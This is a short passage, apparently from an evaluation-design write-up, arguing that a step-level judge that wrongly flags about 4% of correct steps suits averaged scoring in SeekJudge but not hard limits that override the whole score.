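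A judge this unreliable can still be useful when its step scores are only one part of an average, as in SeekJudge, but it would be a poor choice for enforcing a limit that overrides the rest of the score. The figures imply that it wrongly flags about 4% of correct steps. If those errors fell at random, more than half of all flawless twenty-step runs would contain at least one false alarm and lose their whole score. Such limits are better suited to facts that a program can check exactly, such as whether the shop owes money.
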